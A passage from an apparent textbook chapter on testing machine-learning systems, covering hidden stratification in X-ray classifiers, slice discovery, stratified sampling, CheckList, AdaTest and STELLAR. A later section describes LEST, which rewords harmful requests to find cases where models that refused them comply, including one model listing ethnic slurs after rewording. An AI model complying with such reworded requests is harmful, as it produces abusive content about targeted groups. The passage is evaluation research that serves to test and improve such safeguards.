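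Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a neural network trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. He then labelled the pneumothorax X-rays in the test set "drain" or "no drain", and the team scored the network on each group separately.

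The main metric was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen film with a pneumothorax than to a randomly chosen film without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The team also reported *sensitivity*, the share of pneumothoraces that the network flags, at a threshold where it wrongly flags half of the films without a pneumothorax.

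| | All pneumothoraces | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity, with half of the other films flagged | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Even at this very lenient threshold, the network missed 15% of the pneumothoraces without a drain, compared with 1% of those with one. The overall AUC of 0.87 closely matched the figure published for the original system, so it gave no sign of a problem.

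The overall AUC hid the gap because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains. If the tester compares both groups with the same pneumothorax-free films, the overall AUC is the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by group size. At 80%, a network with an AUC of 0.94 on films with drains and 0.5, no better than chance, on the others would have an overall AUC of 0.85.

The published numbers don't quite fit that formula. Weights of 80% and 20% would give an overall AUC of 0.91, but both rows of the table suggest that only about 60% of the pneumothoraces had drains. The team may have compared each group with a different set of other films. The exact scores are therefore somewhat uncertain, though a difference of 0.17 in AUC is large.

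A bigger random sample from the same source would have had the same flaw. According to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, the test images reflected the patients with pneumothoraces whom the hospital saw, so the test set was roughly representative of the hospital's archive. But most of the archive's pneumothorax films were taken after treatment, while the operational profile of a tool meant to alert doctors to new cases consists mainly of films taken before treatment.

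It is less clear why the network did worse without drains. It may have learned to recognise drains, which usually accompany a pneumothorax in the training data. But small untreated pneumothoraces are also hard to see, and the authors note that radiologists commonly miss them. Digitally removing the drain from a film and running the network again would help distinguish these explanations. Testers need to report the gap either way, but developers need to know its cause to repair it.

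### How common the problem is

The team found similar gaps in other data. A network for detecting hip fractures had an overall AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which was often labelled "normal". It was 0.98 for metal implants, which were rarer than fractures or joint disease but are bright and sharp-edged on an X-ray. A tester therefore can't identify the groups to suspect by rarity alone.

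A controlled experiment used CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. Researchers trained a network on the broad labels only, then measured its accuracy on each narrow class. For some narrow classes, accuracy was more than 30 percentage points lower than for the broad class. Chance cannot explain most of these differences, because shuffling the narrow labels at random within each broad class cut the variance between groups by 66% on average. In a second experiment, the researchers removed three quarters of the dolphin images from the training data. Accuracy fell from 78% to 64% on dolphins, but only from 69% to 65% on marine mammals as a whole.

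Hidden stratification is avoidable, at least for subgroups that developers know about. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial chest X-ray classifier on 2,557 studies labelled by three thoracic radiologists. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous form, in which the trapped air builds up pressure. In every subgroup they checked, including patients with and without drains, the classifier's performance was no worse than its overall performance, within a margin of 0.05. Oakden-Rayner was a co-author, but the lead author worked for Annalise.ai, which sells such software. The study covers drains, fractures, air under the skin and the patient's position, so the classifier could still perform worse in other subgroups.

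### Finding subgroups that nobody has labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups. In *schema completion*, experts list the important subgroups before the test and label the test films accordingly. A professional body could agree on one list for everyone to use. However, the method takes a lot of labelling and cannot find a subgroup that the experts left out, and a new treatment or disease can make the list out of date. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* endorses evaluating every relevant subset separately, which requires developers to keep the metadata that identify each one, such as the scanner or the patient's demographic group. No such metadata existed for the drains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method for finding subgroups when metadata are missing, and warns that clinically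 relevant failures do not always follow the categories developers have recorded.

In an *error audit*, an expert looks through the system's wrong answers for a pattern, as Oakden-Rayner did. The expert can notice something that nobody thought to list and has to label only the suspicious subgroup. But the pattern must be visible to a person, and a rare subgroup may produce too few failures for anyone to see a pattern.

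The remaining approach is *slice discovery*, in which an algorithm groups the test inputs and reports the groups with many failures. The team tried a simple version on the pneumothorax films. They used a standard clustering algorithm to group films with similar values in the network's last layer before its output, which summarise each film. In the cluster with many failures, 17% of the films had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few failures. A radiologist comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed this difference. On the limb X-rays, however, the same procedure did not separate out the films showing metal implants or those showing joint disease.

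### Domino, step by step

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduces a more elaborate algorithm that needs labelled test inputs and the classifier's predictions, but no access to the classifier's internals.

The first step is *embedding*, which turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. Domino uses embedding models trained on images paired with text, such as CLIP for photographs, or a model trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports for X-rays. These models also turn phrases into lists that can be compared with those of images, so an X-ray showing a chest drain should get a list similar to that of the phrase "chest drain".

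The second step sorts the images into slices by content and error together. Domino assumes that each slice *j* has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. It then looks for the slices that make the data most probable, where the probability of an image with embedding *z*, true label *y* and prediction *ŷ* is

Σⱼ P(*j*) · P(*z* | *j*) · P(*y* | *j*)^γ · P(*ŷ* | *j*)^γ.

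The exponent γ sets how much weight Domino gives to errors when it groups images. If γ is zero, Domino groups images by content alone. If γ is very large, it groups them mostly by type of error, such as all missed pneumothoraces, whatever they look like. The algorithm starts with provisional slices, calculates how likely each image is to belong to each slice, re-estimates the slices from those probabilities and repeats.

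In the third step, Domino describes each slice in words. It averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, so that the description of a slice of pneumothoraces isn't just "pneumothorax". It then compares the result with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest one.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 problems from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, and planted in each at least one slice on which the classifier did badly. Some slices were rare in the training data, some had wrong labels, and some broke a correlation that held in the rest of the data, as the films without drains did. Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the problems, and earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On photographs, Domino's first-choice phrase was the slice's exact name, or a synonym, in 35% to 41% of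 cases, depending on the type of slice.

So Domino missed nearly two thirds of the known slices. On photographs with a broken correlation, its clustering step also did worse than a naive method that only sorts images by true label and prediction, which puts all the missed cases in one group. The drains are a problem of this type, and Oakden-Rayner began his audit with a similar grouping. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that their tool could give users a false sense of security, and recommend that users still test on accurately labelled, representative data.

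Descriptions can also be wrong when the important feature is the absence of something. Kumail Alhamoud and colleagues found in 2025 that CLIP-type models often do no better than chance on descriptions with a negation. A search for the phrase that best matches a slice of X-rays without chest drains might therefore return "chest drain".

The 36% is a hit rate, and the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. It scores only the reported slice that best matches the planted one, so an algorithm isn't penalized for also reporting meaningless slices. Some of these will arise by chance. Suppose a classifier fails on 5% of films of every kind, and a tester divides 1,000 films into 50 groups of 20. Each group has only a 1.6% chance of containing four or more failures, which would make its failure rate appear to be at least 20%, but there is a 55% chance that this happens in at least one of the 50 groups.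 An algorithm that searches for groups with many failures considers far more than 50 possibilities, so its risk of finding a false slice is greater.

A tester can guard against this by writing down what defines the suspicious slice, then scoring the classifier on new films that fit the description. This works only if the slice is *coherent*, meaning its members share a property that a person can recognise in films the algorithm has never seen. Incoherent slices were a known weakness of the methods before Domino. In 2023 Nari Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people slices from two newer algorithms and asked them where an object detector was failing. The slices helped somewhat compared with a naive baseline, but participants had trouble forming correct hypotheses from them.

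### Splitting a class when its members disagree

When a tester finds that a class mixes different behaviour, the obvious response is to split it. Cheng and Yan (2021) describe a formal procedure for this in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*. Experts define categories, such as time of day with the options "day" and "night". Inputs with the same option in every category form a class. The system shows *believed equivalence* if, within each class, all tests so far have had the same result.

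When a new test gives a different result from an earlier one in its class, the developer can either change the system or refine the classes. To refine them, the developer splits an existing option in two or adds a category that separates the new input from the old ones. For example, if a classifier finds one pneumothorax and misses another in the same class, the tester could add a category with the options "drain" and "no drain".

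A split creates new combinations to test. Cheng and Yan calculate how many for the *t*-way coverage used in combinatorial testing, with γ in place of *t*. (This γ has nothing to do with Domino's.) With *m* categories of at most *S* options each, full coverage from the start takes at most C(*m*, γ) · *S*^γ tests, where C(*m*, γ) is the number of ways to choose γ categories out of *m*. After one split, restoring full coverage takes at most

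C(*m*, γ − 1) · *S*^γ

additional tests. For 50 yes-or-no categories and pairwise coverage, this gives at most 4,900 tests at the start and 200 more after a split.

The bound is very loose. Suppose the split adds a category with a new option that only the new input has. That input already pairs the new option with one answer in each of the 50 old categories. If an input can exist with the new option and the opposite answer in each old category, adding that one input covers the remaining pairs.

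Cheng and Yan tried the procedure on a network that uses six numerical inputs to steer a car within its lane. They counted two tests as agreeing if the network's steering commands fell into the same one of five ranges. After 80,000 tests, the procedure had divided the inputs' ranges into 41, 22, 18, 15, 16 and 3 intervals. It made most of these divisions early because, according to Cheng and Yan, most later tests agreed with earlier ones.

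Another explanation is that most classes were empty. Those intervals form about 11.7 million combinations, or 146 for every test, and a test that lands in an empty class has no earlier result to differ from. The classes also depend on the order in which the algorithm tries the inputs. Reversing that order left the first input with one interval after 1,000 tests instead of 28. Believed equivalence describes the test results so far but gives little reason to expect the next input in a class to behave the same way.

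The rule is also too strict for a classifier that makes occasional mistakes on all kinds of input. Even among the films with drains, the network missed about 1%, and the rule would require splitting the class again for each miss.

### Classes with a constant failure rate

Conventional testing assumes that any member of an equivalence class can stand for the rest, which is called the *uniformity hypothesis*. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) relaxes this for machine learning, requiring only that the probability of failure be the same throughout the class. The tester refines the classes until there is no reason to expect the failure rate to differ within any of them. A class of all pneumothoraces fails this standard because the miss rates in its two parts are 1% and 15%. The films with drains could meet it even though the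 classifier occasionally misses one.

A trained classifier normally gives the same answer each time it is given the same film, so each film either always fails or never does, and the films that fail form a subgroup with a failure rate of 100%. The hypothesis therefore makes sense only for properties that someone can identify without knowing the result, such as a drain or the patient's age. Finding such a property that picks out films with a different failure rate refutes the hypothesis, but a tester who has found none may not have looked hard enough.

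Wiesbrock and Großmann also weight each class by how often they estimate it occurs in use. In an experiment with images of pedestrians, tests spread evenly over the classes gave an accuracy very different from the developers' figure of about 95.5%. Tests that followed the estimated frequencies, including how often properties occur together, came much closer. The tests came from the training data, so the experiment shows that the weighting can reproduce the developers' figure, but not whether that figure holds in real use.

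### How splitting thins the sample

Finer classes are more uniform, but each one contains fewer tests. If a classifier fails on none of 1,000 films, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on its overall failure rate, with 95% confidence. Dividing the same films equally among 50 subgroups leaves 20 in each, so the upper bound for a subgroup is about 14%, even with no failures. Lowering that bound to 1% in every subgroup would take about 15,000 films in total.

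The 14% limit applies to only one subgroup at a time. For all 50 limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, a simple correction reduces the error probability allowed for each from 5% to 0.1%, which raises the limit to 29%. Real subgroups also differ in size. The hip-fracture data contained only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90% sensitivity on them is compatible with a true miss rate from about 3% to 25%.

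Distinguishing similar failure rates takes even more tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point, takes at least 9,326 tests in a single class, even with a 20% risk of error in each direction. They accept that this is far too many to repeat for every class and suggest *stratified sampling*, which divides a fixed number of tests among the classes to estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible.

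Jerzy Neyman published the best way to divide tests among classes in 1934. Each class gets tests in proportion to its share of use multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its failure rate. Suppose 80% of pneumothoraces have drains and a miss rate of 1%, and the rest have a miss rate of 15%. A set of 1,000 films should then include about 527 with drains and 473 without. This reduces the standard error of the overall miss rate from 0.58 percentage points, under proportional allocation, to 0.48. Wiesbrock and Großmann's published formula leaves out the square root. It would assign 237 films with drains and 763 without, and the standard error would again be 0.58. Their formula gives the same standard error as proportional allocation for any set of failure rates.

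Neyman's method improves the estimate of the average, but the problem with the drains did not show up in the average. A tester who mainly wants to know about untreated patients should first set a minimum number of films for that subgroup, then use Neyman's method to allocate the rest.

### What the EU AI Act requires of test data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data sets that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the setting in which it will be used, including its geography. Developers must look for gaps in the data and for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights.

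A test set in which 80% of the pneumothorax cases have drains may represent a hospital's archive, but Article 10's reference to the intended purpose makes it hard to defend for a tool meant to find untreated patients. However, Article 10 does not list subgroups, set a minimum number of cases for each or require a separate score for each. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues wanted regulators to go further and refuse to certify any medical imaging model that had not been carefully tested for hidden stratification.

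These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them on 27 July 2026. High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the second group includes X-ray classifiers that need outside assessment as medical devices.

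## Sentiment classifiers and chat assistants: tests written from a list of capabilities

Nobody can define a group of X-rays by its pixels, so it took a radiologist to notice the chest drains. But ordinary speakers can name many of the properties of a sentence that ought to matter. A sentiment classifier should give different verdicts for "The food is good" and "The food is not good", and the same verdict for "Jon was rude" and "Sean was rude". A tester can list the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, and write test sentences for each.

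Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this idea into a method called CheckList and tried it on three kinds of system. The first, *sentiment classifiers*, label a text as positive, negative or neutral, and companies use them to monitor what customers write. The second kind decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and the third answers questions about a short passage.

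### A grid of capabilities and test types

CheckList is a grid with a row for each capability. The suggested rows are vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, pronouns, who did what to whom, and logical consistency. Testers should add rows for their own task. The columns are three types of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple sentences with known right answers. "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" should come out as positive.
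- An *invariance test* changes a text in a way that should not affect the answer. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should leave the sentiment as it was.
- A *directional expectation test* changes a text so that the answer should move in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled text. Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on real tweets to airlines, and counted an invariance failure only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. A classifier that answered "neutral" to everything would pass every invariance test, but the minimum functionality tests would expose it, which is a good reason to use more than one type of test.

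### From a template to a failure rate

Writing sentences one at a time is slow, so CheckList uses templates with slots, such as:

I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}.

Suppose a tester lists three negations ("didn't", "don't", "can't say I"), four verbs ("love", "like", "enjoy", "admire") and five things ("food", "flight", "service", "crew", "seats"). Every combination of the three lists gives 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I admire the seats". All 60 are negative. If a classifier labels 45 of them positive or neutral, its failure rate is 75%. Google's commercial classifier failed 76.4% of the time on the version of this test that Ribeiro and colleagues built.

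To fill the slots, the tester can use a language model to predict the missing word. For "I really ___ the flight", it predicts "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative lists for later use.

The tester decides the right answer once per template instead of 60 times, so a mistake in the template affects every sentence generated from it. The published results list "negative" as the expected answer for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." That is probably a misprint, but if the template had the same error, the test would fail every classifier that got these sentences right.

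The 60 sentences are also much weaker evidence than 60 independent tests. A classifier that ignores "didn't" will probably fail all 20 sentences containing it, so the failure rate depends on how many negations of each kind the tester listed. Even if the classifier passes all 60 sentences, the tester can't use the rule of three to bound its failure rate, because the sentences weren't drawn from real use.

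The average failure rate for a template can hide a subgroup that fails far more often, just as the average for a diagnosis can. One test gave a question-answering system passages of the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The system wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman, but wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time when the doctor was a man. An equal mix of the two cases would give a failure rate of 46%, which would look like general confusion about negation. Testers should therefore break down the failure rate by the words used to fill the template.

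### Failure rates of models from 2019 and 2020

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and they got similar results in April 2020. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training them further on film reviews. The table shows each system's failure rate on some of the tests.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
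|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism: "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Opinion that changed over time | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Changing a place name (invariance) | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Changing a person's name (invariance) | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
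| Adding a negative phrase (directional) | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

These models are far weaker than current language models, so the percentages are not a guide to systems on sale today. The results are still useful evidence about the method, because all five systems looked good by the usual standards of the time. The commercial services had paying customers and regular testing, while BERT and RoBERTa scored 92.7% and 94.8% on held-out film reviews.

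Some of the highest failure rates reflect the test criterion more than the model's grasp of language. BERT failed on 94.6% of plainly neutral sentences such as "That is a private aircraft". Its training data had only positive and negative labels, so it never learned a neutral category. The testers counted its answer as neutral only if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds.

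The rows of the grid are not equivalence classes, because a model can pass one test in a row and fail another. On pairs of questions, RoBERTa never confused life "before becoming" an agent with life "after becoming" one, but in 34.4% of cases it treated questions about eating before 10pm and eating after 10pm as the same. A tester who had written only the first template would have concluded that the model handles the order of events correctly.

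The rates are also a poor guide to how often users meet a failure. About 18% of the film reviews contained a negation, and BERT got 91.5% of those right, even though it failed on 84.8% of the template sentences with the negation at the end. If it did equally badly on real sentences of that form, they could make up at most about a tenth of the reviews with a negation, or 2% of all reviews, because a larger share would have pulled its accuracy on negation below 91.5%. So a model can fail on most sentences from a template with little effect on users. Whether the failure is worth fixing depends on the operational profile, which CheckList does not supply.

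Template sentences also don't sound much like what real people write. One of the negation tests uses sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". It is meant to isolate one ability, and the research models' good scores on real reviews show why that is useful. The invariance and directional tests are closer to real use because they start from actual tweets, although the phrases they add are artificial too.

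### Whether the list helps people find failures

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, they spent about five hours with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment classifier. The team already had its own benchmarks, including some for negation. It came up with about 30 tests, implemented about 20 and found many bugs it hadn't known about. Some of its ideas were new to the researchers, such as hashtags made of several words run together ("#IHateYou") and implied negation ("I wish it was good"). The session was a demonstration without a control group, and the paper doesn't report how many bugs the team found.

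The second study was an experiment in which eighteen people with experience of language processing each had two hours to test BERT on pairs of questions. They were split into three groups of six. One group got no guidance, another got the list of capabilities, and the third got the list and the template tools. The participants rated the severity of each problem from 1 to 5, and the last row of the table counts tests that revealed a problem rated 3 or higher.

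| Average per person | No guidance | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Sentences or pairs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list, which raised the number of serious bugs found from 2.2 to 5.5. The templates multiplied the number of test cases by about 40 but added less than one more bug, and with six people per group, that difference may be due to chance. Participants rated the severity of their own findings, but a rater who had written no tests gave nearly the same totals.

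People without the list tested only typos, vocabulary and synonyms, apart from a few tests of who did what to whom. This is the best evidence for CheckList. But if experienced people overlook negation and pronouns until someone reminds them, they will probably also overlook whatever the list leaves out.

### A language model that proposes tests

AdaTest is designed to produce tests that a person might not think of. In Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, a large language model proposes tests, and a person rejects the invalid ones, sorts the rest into topics and steers the model towards more promising ones. Once they have found enough bugs, the developers fix them, usually by further training, and testing begins again. The accepted tests help with the repair because they are in effect labelled data, as Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language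 models to find and fix bugs* points out.

In experiments on eight tasks, experts and non-experts were five to ten times more effective at finding bugs with AdaTest than with existing approaches. This figure measures how fast people find failures. Because failures found by following up earlier ones tend to be alike, it does not show how much of the operating domain remains unexplored.

A later experiment suggests that many bugs can remain undetected. The AdaTest developers had repaired a question-matching model on six concepts until they found it hard to make the model fail. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) tested the repaired model with a rival tool, CoDev, and quickly found about five meaningful kinds of bug within each concept. Testers may struggle to find another failure only because they and the language model are no longer producing new kinds of test.

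AdaTest++, introduced in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), gives the tester more control over the exploration. It displays topics as a tree of folders, suggests new topics separately and lets the tester answer "Not sure" when the right output is debatable. In one example, an auditor of a sentiment classifier opened a folder on professions and then one on sanitation work. The classifier failed on four of the six sentences there because it treated the jobs themselves as negative. A list of linguistic capabilities would probably not include sanitation work.

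### Evolving requests to a car assistant

STELLAR leaves the steering to an algorithm. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, developed it at BMW and the Technical University of Munich to test applications built on large language models. One of these is an assistant that recommends places to drivers. STELLAR describes each request by 13 features of three kinds:

- Content features include the type of place, the cuisine, the price and the minimum rating.
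- Style features include politeness, slang and how indirectly the driver asks.
- Perturbation features include missing words, fillers such as "hm", and words replaced by others that sound the same, which imitate errors in speech recognition.

With a few values for each feature, there are 11,664,000 combinations. Combinatorial coverage would reduce that number, but it spends its tests evenly whether or not they reveal anything. STELLAR uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones:

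1. It draws 20 random combinations and removes features that don't fit together, such as a cuisine for a hospital.
2. A language model turns each combination into a request of up to 12 words. A polite request for an Italian bar with a rating of 4 becomes "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".
3. The assistant answers, and a *fitness function* scores the answer between 0 and 1.
4. The algorithm favours requests with low scores and exchanges features between them. Crossing an Italian restaurant rated 4 with a German bar rated 5 might give an Italian bar rated 5. It also changes a few features at random.
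5. It removes near-duplicates, keeps the 20 most promising combinations and repeats the process until time runs out.

The navigation tests use two fitness scores. For the first, a language model acting as judge rates the wording of the answer:

*f*₁ = 0.55*R* + 0.30*D* + 0.15*P*,

where *R* is relevance to the request, *D* is directness and *P* is whether the assistant offers a next step. The weights come from ratings by ten people at BMW. The second score, *f*₂, compares each recommended place with the request, feature by feature, and takes the best match. The type of place has a weight of 2 and every other feature a weight of 1. A test counts as a failure if either score is below 0.75.

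These thresholds can miss a wrong answer and count a correct one as a failure. Suppose a driver asks for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and the assistant finds a Chinese one rated 4. The type and the rating match, so if the total is divided by the sum of the weights, *f*₂ is (2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75, which is not a failure. The judge might still catch the error by marking the answer as only partly relevant. A correct answer that the judge rates as fully verbose gets an *f*₁ of at most 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70, if the lowest level of directness counts as zero, and is a failure. The number of failures therefore depends heavily on the developer's view of what a good answer is. BMW may well care about long-winded answers, but readers may take "failure" to mean something more serious.

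Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with random sampling and four-way combinatorial testing, giving each the same amount of time. They tested two navigation assistants, and they tested bare language models with malicious requests. STELLAR's failure rate was on average 2.2 times that of the best alternative on the malicious requests, and about 2.5 times as high on navigation. With GPT-5-Chat, about a quarter of STELLAR's tests failed in each setting. Because STELLAR evolves its requests to cause failures, drivers would see a different failure rate.

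The researchers also sorted the failures of BMW's own assistant into nine types and showed them to an expert with seven years' experience of testing such systems. He considered all nine realistic, and testers had never seen two of them before. In one, a small change to the request made the assistant search for a place with a garbled name. In the other, the assistant told the driver to apply a technical filter. The researchers conclude that STELLAR is especially good at finding uncommon failures, but their evidence is mixed. STELLAR found 83% of the garbled names but only 60% of the technical messages, one of its lower shares among the nine types. Its highest share, 91%, was for failed calls to the assistant's server, which may have little to do with the wording of a request.

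### More failures or more kinds of failure

A search that builds on its successes tends to keep finding the same failure in new words. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) counters this by adding an archive of failures already found. The new version of the search, STELLAR-D, rewards requests that differ from everything in the archive and regularly replaces the least promising requests with random new ones. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several candidates for each replacement and picks the one furthest from the archive.

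To measure variety, they grouped the failures from all methods into clusters of similar requests and answers. They then drew the same number of failures from each method and calculated the share of clusters that these failures fell into. The table gives the average number of failures per two-hour run across the language models tested, with the share of clusters in brackets.

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-DS | Four-way combinations | Random |
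|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, malicious requests | 207 (50%) | 120 (58%) | 83 (61%) | 77 (65%) |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 (75%) | 91 (86%) | 48 (85%) | 50 (82%) |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 (94%) | 147 (99%) | 122 (94%) | 125 (94%) |
| Car control, open-source | 90 (47%) | 50 (50%) | 57 (28%) | 25 (54%) |

STELLAR-DS finds between a quarter and nearly half fewer failures than STELLAR, but the failures are more varied. Random sampling finds the fewest failures, or close to it, but its failures are the most varied on two of the four systems. On a fifth system, BMW's prototype for controlling windows, lights and heating, random sampling did about as well as STELLAR-DS, finding 144 failures against 147, and each method covered 96% of clusters.

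Combinatorial testing found the least varied failures on the open-source car control system, although it spreads its tests most systematically over the features. Covering the inputs evenly therefore does not ensure that the tests will expose a wide range of failures.

The percentages in the table measure variety per failure, because each method contributed the same number of failures. This suits a team that can examine only 50. If a team can examine them all, the number of clusters in the full set matters more, and STELLAR's much larger set could make up for its repetition. However, the first STELLAR study does not describe equalising the number of failures before comparing coverage, and random sampling still reached more clusters on four of the six language models. A cluster is also only a group of similar texts, so one fault may produce several clusters and several faults may share one.

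### Tests derived from a developer's own claims

CheckList's rows come from linguistics and STELLAR's features from interviews and databases. Testers can also use what developers say about their models. AI companies publish *system cards*, documents that describe how a model behaves and how they tested it. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) treats the safety claims in these documents as a specification, which the digit recogniser did not have.

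The LEST method starts by extracting claims. A program collected 178 candidate statements on self-harm, violence and bias from the system cards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and three researchers accepted 56 of them as claims. Only 29 of these could be tested by sending the model a prompt. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider cannot repeat.

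The researchers then searched 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, for a prompt to test each claim, and found one for 17 of the 29 claims. A benchmark can therefore include prompts in a relevant category, such as "violence", without testing any of the developer's claims about violence.

The next step requires an oracle. For 11 claims, the researchers judged that answering a harmful request would count against the claim, and the benchmark covered nine of those claims. LEST created 1,836 new prompts from the 97 requests by replacing words with near-synonyms, adding or removing adjectives and adverbs, switching between "I" and "someone", paraphrasing, or naming a different social group. LEST checks for cases where a model refuses the original request but complies with the altered version.

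Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. On the altered prompts, a majority vote of three automated judges flagged 312 changes from refusal to compliance. The researchers checked all 312 by hand and confirmed 19, which they read as contradicting six of the nine claims. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs against another when the request was reworded, and did so again in four more runs.

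How damaging this is depends on the claim. A single counterexample refutes a claim that a model never does something, but hardly affects a claim that it rarely does. The slurs count against a sentence in the system card that describes the model's answers to one bias benchmark and ends by saying that the model does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. Applying that sentence to every request is a broad reading. The three researchers agreed only moderately on which claims a failure to refuse would contradict, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.457, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

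A specification written by the developer also limits the tests to topics the developer chose. In the sections examined, all 25 claims about GPT-5.5 concerned harmful and violent content, so this method could not test what the company says about bias or self-harm. The method can check whether a model behaves as its developer claims, but someone else has to identify what the specification leaves out.

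### Automated judges and false alarms

The drop from 312 to 19 matters for every method that uses a language model as its oracle. People who checked a sample of 150 altered prompts found that 89% kept the harmful intent of the original, but among the 312 apparent failures, only 28% clearly did. A model should answer a prompt that has lost its harmful meaning, so the few defective prompts produced many of the apparent failures. The judges added more by mistaking refusals or harmless replies for compliance.

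In the roughly 3,400 tests where the model had refused the original, the apparent failure rate was 9.1% and the confirmed rate about 0.6%. Moshood and colleagues checked only the cases that the judges had flagged, so the confirmed rate leaves out any failures the judges missed and may be too low.

STELLAR is vulnerable to the same problem, and its search may make it worse. Its judge for navigation had an F1 score of 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses, but Sorokin and colleagues measured this on only 30 pairs of requests and answers. Two experts who reviewed 50 generated requests considered 93.5% valid on average. Both figures describe ordinary cases, whereas an evolutionary search keeps any request that gets a low score, whether the assistant was wrong, the request made no sense or the judge made a mistake, and then generates more like it. The share of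 false alarms among the reported failures could therefore be much higher than the judge's average error suggests. Sorting the failures into types showed that many were real, but the paper doesn't report the overall share of false alarms. People could estimate it by checking a random sample of the reported failures, and could check a sample of the passes to see what the judge had missed.

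## Steering networks: covering neurons instead of inputs

The methods so far choose tests based on the inputs. Testers of ordinary programs also check which lines of code the tests have run, a measure called code coverage. As with the digit recogniser, testers learn almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage, because nearly any input runs all the code.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks, including three that steer a car. Each steering network takes a picture from a camera behind the windscreen and outputs a steering-wheel angle. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code in all 15 networks, and for most networks a single input was enough. Inputs differ in the numbers the code produces, and so in which neurons output large values.

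Pei and colleagues therefore proposed measuring test coverage by neurons instead of lines of code. Ten random inputs covered at most 34% of the neurons in any network, and only 2.5% to 3.9% in the steering networks.

### Neuron coverage on a small network

A neuron is *active* on an input if its output exceeds a threshold *t*, which the tester chooses. The *neuron coverage* of a test set *T* is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

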